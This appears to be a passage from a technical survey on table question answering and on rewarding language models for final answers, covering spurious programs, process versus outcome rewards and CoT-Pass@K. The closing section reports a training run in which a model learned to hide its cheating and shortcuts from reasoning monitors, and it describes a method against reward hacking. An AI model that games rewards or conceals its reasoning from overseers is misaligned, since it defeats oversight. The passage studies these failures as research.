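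### How TAPAS chooses cells and an operator

*TAPAS* (Herzig, Nowak and colleagues, 2020) builds a table reader on BERT, a pretrained language model that turns each piece of a text into a vector. The input is the question followed by the table, written out as one sequence of words. This loses the table's layout, so the input also includes each word's row and column numbers. If a column contains numbers or dates, the input also includes each value's rank within the column. In the race table in the first section, the time 46.62 is in row 3 and column 4, and it has rank 1 because it is the smallest of the five times.

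Before training on questions, Herzig and colleagues trained the network on 6.2 million Wikipedia tables and the text around them. They hid some words and cells, and the network learned to predict them.

To answer a question, TAPAS selects a column and gives each cell in it a probability of being selected. It then applies the most likely of four operators (count, sum, average or none) to all cells with a probability above 0.5. For "How many times did the athlete finish 1st?", it should select the two cells that contain "1st" and count them.

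### Training on three kinds of answers

The training data give only the answer, so the method depends on what the answer looks like.

If the answer is text from the table, such as "Thailand", the matching cell becomes the target. Training raises the probability of selecting the Venue column and the Thailand cell, and of using no operator. Herzig and colleagues left out examples where an answer matched several cells.

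If the answer is a number that appears in no cell, the network has to compute it, and the data reveal neither the cells nor the operator. Earlier parsers would have searched for programs that give this number. TAPAS instead computes a "soft" result for every operator. If *p*(*c*) is the probability of selecting cell *c* and *T*(*c*) is its value, then

COUNT = Σ *p*(*c*), SUM = Σ *p*(*c*) · *T*(*c*), AVERAGE = SUM / COUNT.

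The model averages the three results, weighting each by its operator's probability, and compares this prediction with the right answer. The loss grows with the size of the error, and an extra term penalises choosing no operator. The whole calculation is smooth, so training can adjust the selection of cells and operator together in small steps, much as in Neural Programmer.

Suppose the question is "What was the athlete's average time in the relays?" and the answer is 181.185. The network has picked the Time column and gives the two relay times a probability of 0.9 each and the other three times 0.1 each. The soft count is 2.1, the soft sum 340.2 and the soft average 162.0. If the probabilities are 0.1 for count, 0.1 for sum and 0.8 for average, the prediction is 163.8, which is too low.

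Training could correct this by selecting the relay times with probability 1 and the others with probability 0, which gives 181.4. But it could also move 0.1 of the probability from average to sum, which gives 181.6. Both changes nearly remove the error, although the second makes the wrong operator more likely.

The third kind of answer is a number that also appears in a cell. In a table of wrestlers, for example, the answer 7 might be a cell entry for the number of times someone was champion, or a count of rows. If the probability TAPAS currently assigns to using no operator is above a threshold, training treats the answer as a cell, and otherwise as a computed number. Herzig and colleagues took this idea from hard EM, and it carries the same risk of reinforcing an early mistake.

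### A small program that can be spurious

Herzig and colleagues call the selected cells and the operator a minimal program. Like the programs of earlier parsers, it is latent and can be spurious.

The answer to "How many times did the athlete finish 1st?" is 2, so counting any two cells in a column gives the right answer. The race table has five columns with ten pairs of cells each, so there are 50 such selections. Only five of them, one per column, use the two rows with a win. One of the other 45 counts the two relays. The soft calculation avoids listing these programs, but counting the relays has the same loss as counting the wins, so the network can learn the difference only from other questions.

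Such errors seem to have been uncommon after training. Herzig and colleagues examined 200 predictions on WikiTableQuestions by hand and found that 96% of the correct answers that used an operator also had the right cells. They do not state how many answers that percentage is based on.

This check can't reveal much about answers copied from a single cell. For "Where did the last 1st place finish occur?", the minimal program is "select the cell Thailand", whether the network selected it by finding the last win, the slowest win or the year before the last row. The steps that distinguished the correct program from the spurious ones in the first section now happen inside the network, so the minimal program doesn't include them.

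The small set of operators also limits which questions TAPAS can answer. It cannot subtract the years of two wins to find the time between them. It also cannot count the actors whose average rating is above 4, because that requires one calculation inside another. In 16% of the errors that Herzig and colleagues examined, the answer was text that did not appear in the table, so no selection of cells could produce it.

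### Learning to imitate a database

*TAPEX* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) removed the operators as well. It uses BART, a pretrained language model that takes one text as input and generates another. Given the question and the table, it generates the answer word by word, so it can in principle produce any answer.

To teach the network about calculations, Liu and colleagues first trained it to imitate a program that runs SQL queries. They took about 1,500 tables from the WikiTableQuestions training set and filled query templates with random column names and entries. A real database program ran each query, and the network learned to write the result from the query and the table alone. After up to five million such examples, they trained it on ordinary questions and answers.

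TAPEX gave the correct result for 89.6% of nearly 20,000 new queries over unseen tables. This is impressive for a network that writes results directly, but a database program does not make such errors. TAPEX can therefore give a wrong answer even when it has interpreted the question correctly.

TAPEX also benefited indirectly from annotated programs. Its query templates came from SQUALL, a dataset of SQL queries that people wrote for WikiTableQuestions questions. The network was trained on the kinds of calculation that the questions require, though never on which query belonged to which question.

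Learning to run queries did not help the network write them. When Liu and colleagues trained it to translate questions into SQL, it did about as well as BART without the extra training. They suggest that a parser can learn that "total" calls for a sum without being able to add.

### Pretraining mattered more than dropping the program

The next table compares these systems with parsers that write programs. It shows the share of test questions each one answered correctly after training on answers.

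| System | Output | Pretrained on | WikiTableQuestions | WikiSQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Structured attention | program | no language model | 44.5% | 79.3% |
| Hard EM | program | text | – | 83.9% |
| Hard EM, with queries run during writing | program | text | – | 87.2% |
| Parser using TaBERT | program | text and tables | 52.3% | – |
| Parser using GraPPa | program | text and tables | 52.7% | 84.7% |
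| TAPAS | cells and operator | text and tables | 48.8% | 83.6% |
| BART | answer | text | 38.0% | 85.8% |
| TAPEX | answer | text, then SQL results | 57.5% | 89.5% |

Other researchers pretrained the language models TaBERT and GraPPa on tables and used them inside parsers. *Table Pre-training* (2022) explains that GraPPa learned to predict which columns and operations a sentence requires. The WikiSQL figures are only roughly comparable, because about 2% of the official answers are wrong and Herzig and colleagues used corrected ones.

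The clearest comparison is between BART and TAPEX, which have the same network and write answers in the same way, without a program. TAPEX is also pretrained on SQL results, and this pretraining accounts for its whole gain over BART of 19.5 points on WikiTableQuestions and 3.7 on WikiSQL.

TAPAS also depended on pretraining. In a test with a shorter training schedule, leaving out the Wikipedia tables lowered its accuracy on the WikiTableQuestions development set from 29.0% to 17.9%. The full version reached 42.6% on the test set when trained on WikiTableQuestions alone, and the 48.8% shown in the table with additional training on SQA, the dataset of linked questions.

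Models that answer without a program did not consistently do better or worse than parsers. On WikiTableQuestions, BART did worse than a parser without a pretrained language model, while TAPEX did better than the parsers pretrained on tables. In each comparison, the models differ in more than their output, so the results can't show how much omitting the program helped or hurt.

Mouravieff, Piwowarski and Lamprier (2024), in *Training Table Question Answering via SQL Query Decomposition*, came closer to such a test. Starting from TAPEX, they trained networks to carry out some steps of a query and leave the rest to ordinary code. In the best version, the network selects the relevant rows and columns and writes out their values, and the code does the grouping, counting and arithmetic. This version answered 59.0% of the WikiTableQuestions test questions correctly, and TAPEX answered 55.5% in the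 same comparison. However, the new version's training used extra information from the annotated SQL queries in SQUALL.

Mouravieff and colleagues also report that a parser writing SQL answered 50.4% of the questions correctly on cleaned tables but only 23.2% on the original ones, where a cell may mix numbers and text. A query that compares numbers may fail if a cell contains a stray unit or footnote, which a network that reads the cells itself can ignore.

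### A check on nested tables

On *HiTab*, a dataset of tables with nested headings, TAPAS answered 38.9% of the test questions correctly. The best executable parser trained on answers alone, which used Memory Augmented Policy Optimization (MAPO), answered 40.7% correctly. With roughly 1,600 test questions, this difference could easily be due to chance.

The two systems also differ in more than their output. TAPAS had the advantage of pretraining on tables, but the parser used a program language that Cheng and colleagues had designed for nested headings. With MAPO's original language, the parser's accuracy was only 29.2%. Using programs can therefore help or hurt accuracy, depending on how well their language suits the tables.

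TAPAS had an accuracy close to the parser's but had hardly learned to calculate. Of the questions it answered correctly, 98.7% required only selecting cells. It has no operator for differences, which are common in these tables, and it can't combine cells from different columns.

Cheng and colleagues report no spurious rate for TAPAS, probably because a selected cell is hard to compare with a handwritten program. The extra annotations raised the accuracy of TAPAS by only 1.2 points, compared with 8.4 points for the parser trained with maximum marginal likelihood (MML).

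### Text or code in current language models

A large language model can answer a question about a table in text, or write SQL or Python and run it. *TableRoute* (Wang, Gan and Qi, 2026) compares these options for tables of different sizes. It also tests a mixture, in which a few operations first reduce the table to the relevant part and the model answers from that. The figures are averages over three models from 2024: Qwen2.5-72B, Llama 3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini.

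| Tables | Answer from whole table | Answer from reduced table | Run a query | Choose a method per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiTableQuestions, mostly short | 75.2% | 73.8% | 64.6% | 78.8% |
| Longer tables from WikiTableQuestions | 41.0% | 61.3% | 59.5% | 67.6% |
| Database tables, mostly too large for the model's input | – | – | 70.4% | 75.7% |

Reading the whole table worked better than running a query when the table was short, but much worse when it was long. Accuracy fell most steeply on questions that require arithmetic or aggregation, such as computing a total. Newer models can probably handle longer tables, but a table too long for a model's input limit still has to be searched or queried.

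Selecting the right part of a large table is also difficult. *TableRouter* (2026), a separate system despite the similar name, builds a short prompt from the parts of the table that seem relevant to the question. On tables with more than 100,000 rows, it scored 47.2% to 61.1% with three language models, compared with 26.4% to 33.3% for the strongest alternatives.

Running code prevents arithmetic mistakes but not misunderstandings. Wang and colleagues classified 200 wrong answers for each table size. On the short tables, 44% came from matching the question to the wrong column, value or operation, and 24% from faulty calculation. On the largest tables, where a program does the calculations, such mismatches still caused 52% of the errors. Another 41% came from faults in reducing the table or in the program, such as a wrong filter.

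The programming language also matters. In *Data Analysis in the Wild* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.545 on 145 questions when it wrote Python and 0.241 when it wrote SQL. GPT-4o scored 0.303 with Python and 0.145 with SQL. The SQL queries more often had syntax errors or used the wrong columns. A poor result for SQL is therefore not evidence against programs in general.

Models are also limited when they must write the program in one attempt. *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs* (2026) argues that the right code for a complex question often depends on the data, so a model may have to look at intermediate results before it can continue.

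### Damaged and altered tables

Untidy tables used to be a strong argument for answering directly. In *An Empirical Investigation of Robustness in Large Language Models under Tabular Distortions*, Dutta, Nigam and colleagues (2026) tested whether this still holds. They made 506 damaged versions of WikiTableQuestions tables, for example by replacing a 5 with an S, or by shifting a column down so that its values were in the wrong rows. A person could still work out the original answer from each damaged table.

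| Model | Clean, text only | Clean, with code | Damaged, text only | Damaged, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 81.4% | 84.0% | 60.9% | 65.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 88.0% | 87.6% | 72.5% | 78.9% |

Code helped more on the damaged tables than on the clean ones. Unlike the earlier SQL parser, these models read the table before writing code, and they can use the code to repair the damage. When the instructions mentioned possible damage, accuracy with code rose to 74.1% for GPT-5.4 and 84.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. Shifted columns remained difficult, and the best accuracy on them was 57.4%.

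These tests keep the right answer the same, so they can't detect a model that answers from memory instead of reading the table. This is a real possibility with tables from Wikipedia, which language models have probably seen in training. Wang and Liu (2026), in *The Table Says Otherwise*, therefore wrote 214 questions for two versions of a database, one with real information about countries, clubs and players and one with some of it altered. Strong models could often look up a single altered fact, but they were less reliable when a question required them to combine tables or compare dates. The gap between the two versions suggests that the models sometimes relied on memorized facts.

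A program that looks up a player's club returns whatever club the database lists, so it can't make this mistake unless the model has written the remembered answer into the program.

### What the missing program hides

A network that writes the answer directly is trained to maximise

Σ log *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*), summed over the training examples.

In this formula, *p*(*y* | *x*, *w*) is the probability that the network writes answer *y* to question *x* about table *w*. There is no program *z* to sum over, so a failed search for a correct program can't stall training. But the objective still depends only on the answer. On the race table, a network that finds the last win and one that finds the slowest win both write "Thailand" and receive the same score. A network can also learn to answer from the first row, as Neural Programmer did.

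A person can see the mistake in the program with Time in place of Index, but the network gives only the word "Thailand". Changing Thailand's time to 46.05 could reveal the mistake, but this test is less informative for a network than for a program, which applies the same procedure to both tables. A network may switch procedures when the table changes, so a right answer on the altered table doesn't prove that the original answer came from the right procedure.

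A model that answers without a program can still write out its reasoning, which a person can check for mistakes. Unlike a program, the reasoning is not run by a computer to produce the answer, so the answer may not follow from it. Writing out the reasoning can also improve the answers. In *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026), the model Table-R1-7B scored 82.3% when it reasoned in writing first and 69.8% when it answered immediately.

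These drawbacks may matter little for a single question about a short table, and it is useful to be able to answer without a fixed set of operations. Programs are better for exact calculations and very large tables. They are also better for questions that people ask repeatedly, because a person can check a query once and rerun it on new data, whereas each direct answer needs its own check.

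## Language models rewarded for final answers

Developers now train many language models much like the parsers described earlier. The model writes out its reasoning and an answer, software compares the answer with the right one, and training makes the whole text more likely if they match. This training signal is called an *outcome reward* because it depends only on the final result. The reasoning corresponds to the latent program, since it is usually missing from the training data. Like a spurious program, faulty reasoning can reach the right answer and still receive a reward of 1.

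If *r* is the reasoning that the model writes for question *x*, the probability of the right answer *y* is

P(*y* | *x*) = Σ *p*(*r* | *x*) · *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*), summed over all texts *r* that the model could write.

For a semantic parser, the second factor is *R*(*z*), which is 1 or 0 because a computer runs the program. A language model itself writes the answer after the reasoning, so the factor can have any value between 0 and 1. When the model writes an SQL query instead, a computer runs it, and the problem is almost the same as for the earlier parsers.

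### Training on reasoning that reached the right answer

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022) introduced an early version of this training in *STaR*. They started with GPT-J, a language model with six billion parameters, and a few worked examples. They had the model write reasoning and an answer for each training question. They then kept the texts with right answers, trained the original model on them, and used the improved model to write the next round. Discarding the wrong answers has the same effect as giving them a reward of 0, so the method approximates expected-reward training.

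A question that the model never answers correctly contributes nothing to this loop. For such questions, Zelikman and colleagues gave the model the right answer, prompted it for reasoning that leads to that answer, and then trained it on the reasoning as if there had been no hint. Muhlgay and colleagues had tried something similar with their "expert" parser, which was given the target world, but it did worse than ordinary beam search. In *STaR*, using hints in training raised accuracy from 68.8% to 72.5% on CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions with five options each. The same model scored 60.0% when trained to give answers without reasoning. The hints may have been safer here because a pretrained model tends to write plausible explanations even when it is given the answer, whereas the parser had learned little about language.

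Some of the explanations were still bad. One question asks where a small dog is likely to be barking after a squirrel ran up to its home. The model's explanation was that squirrels are not small dogs, but its answer, "tree", was correct. In another case, a model that had seen hints during training wrote that people wait for flights at an airport, then chose "train station" because the hint gave that answer.

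With five options, a random guess is right 20% of the time, and choosing by simple word similarity is right about 30% of the time. In addition problems, however, wrong working nearly always gives a wrong sum. When Zelikman and colleagues made the model's output more random to collect more right answers, more of those answers came from wrong reasoning. Even on addition, the written working became meaningless and the model stopped improving. They warned that questions with two options would produce many poor explanations. NLVR's true-or-false sentences had caused the same difficulty for semantic parsers.

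Selecting explanations by their answers seemed to improve the reasoning somewhat. Twenty crowd workers compared explanations for only 50 questions, all of which the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the later explanation higher.

### Feedback on answers and feedback on steps

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) measured how often right answers came with wrong reasoning. They used a 70-billion-parameter model and GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. Some versions of the model learned from final answers alone, with a method like *STaR*, and others learned to imitate solutions written by people.

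For each problem, the trained model wrote 96 solutions. The system then took the most common answer or used a *reward model*, a second network that scores solutions. One reward model learned to predict whether the final answer would be right. Another was trained on 1,560 solutions for which people had judged whether the steps so far were correct.

For each system, annotators then checked the steps in 200 solutions with right answers. The last column below therefore gives the spurious rate among right answers.

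| Training | Choice among 96 solutions | Wrong answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | most common answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Written solutions | most common answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | reward model trained on answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | reward model trained on answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | reward model trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |
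| Scores from a reward model trained on answers | the same kind of reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

In the first two rows, the answers are about equally accurate, but training on final answers led to many more reasoning errors. Multiplying the two success rates gives the share of problems solved without a wrong step, about 61% in the first row and 69% in the second. The error rates are uncertain because annotators often disagreed. If both annotators had to find a mistake, the rate is 7.9% in the first row and 4.8% in the second. If one was enough, the rates are 31.7% and 18.0%, so the first row has the higher error rate either way.

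Some of these errors are less serious than a spurious program. In one problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice on each of three daily outings, and the question is how many masks he uses in two days. The model correctly multiplied 2 by 3 and then by 2, but wrote that Tyrion "goes out 6 face masks every day". Although that sentence makes no sense, the same calculation would give the right answer if the problem had different numbers.

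The reward model was trained on labels that recorded whether the final answer was right, but its predictions agreed more often with people's labels for the steps (85%) than with those training labels (77%). Uesato and colleagues suggest that recognising a correct step is easier than working out the answer. They add that this may depend on the lack of spurious solutions in maths, and cite Goldman and colleagues' work on semantic parsing as a contrast. On NLVR, where about half of all programs give the right answer for a picture, training a reward model on answers would do much less to teach it what a correct step looks like.

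*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) compared reward models trained on step labels with reward models trained on final answers. It used models based on GPT-4 and MATH, a set of hard competition problems. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions. The reward model trained on these labels scores a solution by multiplying the probabilities that each step is correct. The solution it scored highest among many had the right final answer for 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from newer maths and science exams, it reached 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

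These two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues also trained smaller reward models on identical solutions and changed only the labels. Labels for each step worked best, followed by a single label for the whole solution from the large step-trained model, and then labels based on the final answer. The gap between the last two is more relevant here because Lightman and colleagues attribute it to solutions that reach the right answer through wrong reasoning. The large model often labels these solutions incorrect, but a check of the final answer labels them correct.

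The experiments tested how well a reward model picks from solutions that a fixed model has already written, and did not include reinforcement learning. Lightman and colleagues graded the chosen solutions by their final answers, so the 78.2% may include some solutions with faulty steps.

### Mistakes that leave the answer unchanged

Later work found such solutions in stronger models too. In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025; a different Wang from those cited earlier) had people check solutions to competition problems written by general Llama models and by Qwen models specialised in maths. The researchers counted a right answer as a false positive if the solution skipped essential steps, made an unjustified assumption, miscalculated or misunderstood a concept.

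In one problem, the answer is the whole-number part of ∛4 + ∛2 + 1. The model calculated the sum as 3.318 when it is about 3.847, but the answer was still correct because both numbers start with 3. This resembles a spurious program, because the same mistake would give a wrong answer if the answer were the first decimal place instead.

Another model was given a contest problem whose answer is a remainder after division by 1,000. It described seven steps without carrying out any of them, then gave the right answer, 245. A random guess would be right only once in a thousand times, so the model had probably seen the problem in its training data. Having many possible answers makes lucky guesses rare, but it doesn't prevent a model from giving an answer it remembers.

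False positives were more common on harder problems, and general models produced them more often than specialised ones. Even a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters had a lower rate than a Llama model with 70 billion, which skipped steps more often. Generating more solutions and choosing the best with a reward model raised accuracy but did not eliminate false positives. Wang and colleagues did not test models trained to reason at length, so the results may not hold for current systems.

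*Boosting Process-Correct CoT Reasoning by Modeling Solvability of Multiple-Choice QA* (2025) starts from a related observation, that a model's right answers often come with wrong explanations on questions it rarely gets right. To see why, suppose faulty reasoning reaches the right answer in 2% of attempts. If correct reasoning reaches it in another 78%, one right answer in 40 is spurious. If correct reasoning reaches it in only 2%, half are. Outcome rewards are therefore least reliable on the questions a model rarely gets right, where it has the most to learn.

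Accidental matches are also common when models are trained to write SQL, probably because many queries return a single number or a short list. In Zhu and Choi's training run, a solver flagged about a third of the rewarded queries as wrong. But Rai and colleagues tried a stricter reward and saw no clear improvement, so it is still uncertain how much these false rewards harm the trained model.

### The case that outcome rewards favour correct reasoning

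Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that training on answers improves reasoning without checking it. Their argument concerns GRPO, the method mentioned earlier that samples a group of solutions to each problem. It gives each solution an *advantage*

*A* = (*R* − μ) / σ,

where *R* is the solution's reward, μ the group's average reward and σ the standard deviation. Training makes solutions with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

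Let *c* be the probability that the model reasons correctly on this problem. Let α be the probability of a right answer after correct reasoning, and β the probability after flawed reasoning. The average reward is then *c*α + (1 − *c*)β. For a large group, subtracting this from α and from β gives the average advantages:

correct reasoning: (1 − *c*)(α − β) / σ

flawed reasoning: −*c*(α − β) / σ.

When α is larger than β, the first is positive and the second negative, so Wen and colleagues conclude that training makes correct reasoning more likely. They acknowledge that α may not always be larger, because a model can have a wrong habit that happens to give right answers.

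But even when α is larger than β, a shortcut can succeed more often than the average for flawed reasoning suggests. Suppose a model's solutions to one problem fall into three kinds.

| Reasoning | Share of solutions | Right answers | Average advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 20% | 90% | +1.07 |
| Shortcut that works on this problem | 20% | 100% | +1.28 |
| Other flawed reasoning | 60% | 0% | −0.78 |
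| All flawed reasoning together | 80% | 25% | −0.27 |

The theorem's condition holds, with α = 0.9 and β = 0.25, and flawed reasoning has a negative advantage on average. But the shortcut has a larger advantage than correct reasoning, which sometimes ends in a mistake.

The theorem would also apply to semantic parsers, which is a reason to doubt that it rules out the problem of spurious programs. In the earlier example, where a spurious program has probability 0.1 and a correct one 0.001, α is 1 and β is about 0.1. Both programs have the same positive advantage, but an update in the simplified model lowered the probability of the correct one. A positive advantage therefore doesn't guarantee that a rare solution becomes more likely.

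Whether training favors correct reasoning depends on how common each kind of reasoning is at the start and on whether a shortcut keeps working on other problems. Pretraining makes correct reasoning more common at the start. An untrained parser initially favors short, meaningless programs, while a language model pretrained on many explanations often begins with a sensible procedure. *STaR* also depended on a model that began with some sensible reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues could not get its training loop started with GPT-2, an older and weaker model, even on addition.

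### Counting only sound solutions

Wen and colleagues' experiments support their view better than the theorem does. The experiments address a dispute about *Pass@K*, the probability that at least one of *K* attempts has the right answer. Yue and colleagues found in 2025 that, with one attempt, trained models do better than their original versions, but the original models catch up when *K* is large. This suggested that training only makes existing solutions more likely and doesn't teach new ones.

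With many attempts, however, a model has many chances to reach the right answer by accident. Wen and colleagues therefore introduced *CoT-Pass@K*, which counts an attempt only if the reasoning is also correct ("CoT" stands for "chain of thought", a common name for written reasoning). If *D* of *G* sampled solutions meet both conditions, the estimate is

CoT-Pass@K = 1 − C(*G* − *D*, *K*) / C(*G*, *K*),

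where C(*n*, *K*) is the number of ways to choose *K* items from *n*. Suppose four of ten solutions have the right answer but only one of these has sound reasoning. With three attempts, Pass@K is 1 − 20/120, or 83%, and CoT-Pass@K is 1 − 84/120, or 30%.

The study compared the model Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained on answers to maths problems. On two sets of competition problems, from 2024 and 2025, the original model caught up with the trained model on the usual measure. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead for every *K* up to 1,024. The 2025 problems are better evidence because they appeared after the original model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on two easier sets, and there was none on a set with many physics problems.

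There were too many solutions to check by hand, so a model with eight billion parameters judged the reasoning in each one several times. Wen and colleagues checked some of its verdicts on difficult problems themselves. The judge is still a weak point, because Wang and colleagues had found that even GPT-4o was poor at spotting flawed solutions with right answers. The newer judge may be better, but it may also be biased toward the thorough style that training encourages.

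When Wen and colleagues repeated the training themselves, the share of right answers with correct reasoning rose from the first steps onward, but slowly. After 180 steps, the model answered most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, yet a substantial share of these solutions still had flawed reasoning. The reward can do little more to correct that reasoning, because when every solution in a group has the right answer, all the advantages are zero and the question no longer affects training.

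Papers from 2026 disagree about what rewarding language models for final answers achieves. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, lists evidence that this training changes only 1% to 4% of the words or word pieces a model writes, always to alternatives the original model already ranked among its top five. It also lists evidence that trained models can solve problems the original model could not, especially complex ones. According to *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026), the training changes what a model writes but not how it represents arithmetic errors internally.

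*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) comes closest to the older work on spurious programs. In its simplified model, a problem has a common wrong approach and a rare correct one. Training on a limited number of samples can converge on the wrong approach before the correct one appears, so the trained model loses a solution that the original could find. Semantic parsers had the same problem when their search kept missing the correct program.

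### Reasoning that did not produce the answer

A spurious program at least shows how the parser got its answer, whereas a language model's written reasoning may not show how the model got its own. Subramanian and colleagues found that a neural module can do a different job from the one its name suggests. Similarly, a language model can write one argument while its internal calculations reach the answer another way. The solution that ended in 245 is an obvious case, since none of its seven steps could have produced a number.

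To test whether a language model's answer depends on its reasoning, researchers cut the reasoning off early, insert a mistake or replace it with filler text. If the answer stays the same, the model probably didn't need the reasoning. *CRoS* (2026) cites recent work showing that rewarding final answers doesn't guarantee that the reasoning affects the answer or is enough to derive it. It proposes rewarding models for reasoning that their answers depend on.

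Such a reward addresses only part of the problem. On the race table, the program that picks the slowest win produces the answer "Thailand", and changing the program would change the answer, but it is still the wrong program. Likewise, a language model's answer can depend on its reasoning even when that reasoning is wrong.

### Rewarding the steps

The obvious remedy is to reward correct steps as well as correct answers. In Uesato and colleagues' experiments, feedback on steps was associated with fewer reasoning errors, and Lightman and colleagues found that it made reward models better at choosing solutions. But labeling steps is expensive. *Reinforcing Chain-of-Thought Reasoning with Self-Evolving Rubrics* (2026) adds that a fixed reward model often becomes outdated during training, because the model being trained starts to write solutions unlike those the reward model learned to judge.

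*Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) questions whether the labels are necessary. It proves that, under standard assumptions about the training data, learning from outcomes instead of steps increases the amount of data needed by at most a factor that grows polynomially with the number of steps. This result concerns how efficiently a model can learn to earn rewards, so it doesn't help when a spurious solution earns the same outcome reward as a correct one.

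In mathematics, formal proofs make steps easier to check, because software such as Lean verifies each one. Someone must still check that the formal statement matches the original question, much as someone must check that an annotated SQL query matches its question.

Another risk of scoring ordinary written reasoning is that the model learns to change the text instead of its behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes an example from Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). In a small training run that was not part of any production model, training put direct pressure on the model's written reasoning.

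Over the run, words associated with cheating became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, but signs of cheating in the solutions increased by 26%. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the number of unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled. In a comparable run where the reasoning was no longer visible to the training process, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, so the pressure on the reasoning likely caused the model to mention them less often.

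The Gemini figures are about shortcuts, so they don't directly test the effect of rewarding mathematically correct steps. But the incentive is similar, because a reward for steps that look correct can also teach a model to write a convincing solution for an answer it found some other way. A person reading the solution would have more trouble noticing that the model hadn't used those steps to find the answer.

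Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It*, tried to avoid this incentive. When a monitor detects cheating, their method confines the resulting update to a separate set of parameters, which they remove after training. Because the model isn't penalised for the cheating that the monitor detects, training puts less pressure on it to learn to cheat undetected. In their experiments, removing the parameters also prevented some cheating that the monitor had missed. They tested the method only on small models with simple monitors.
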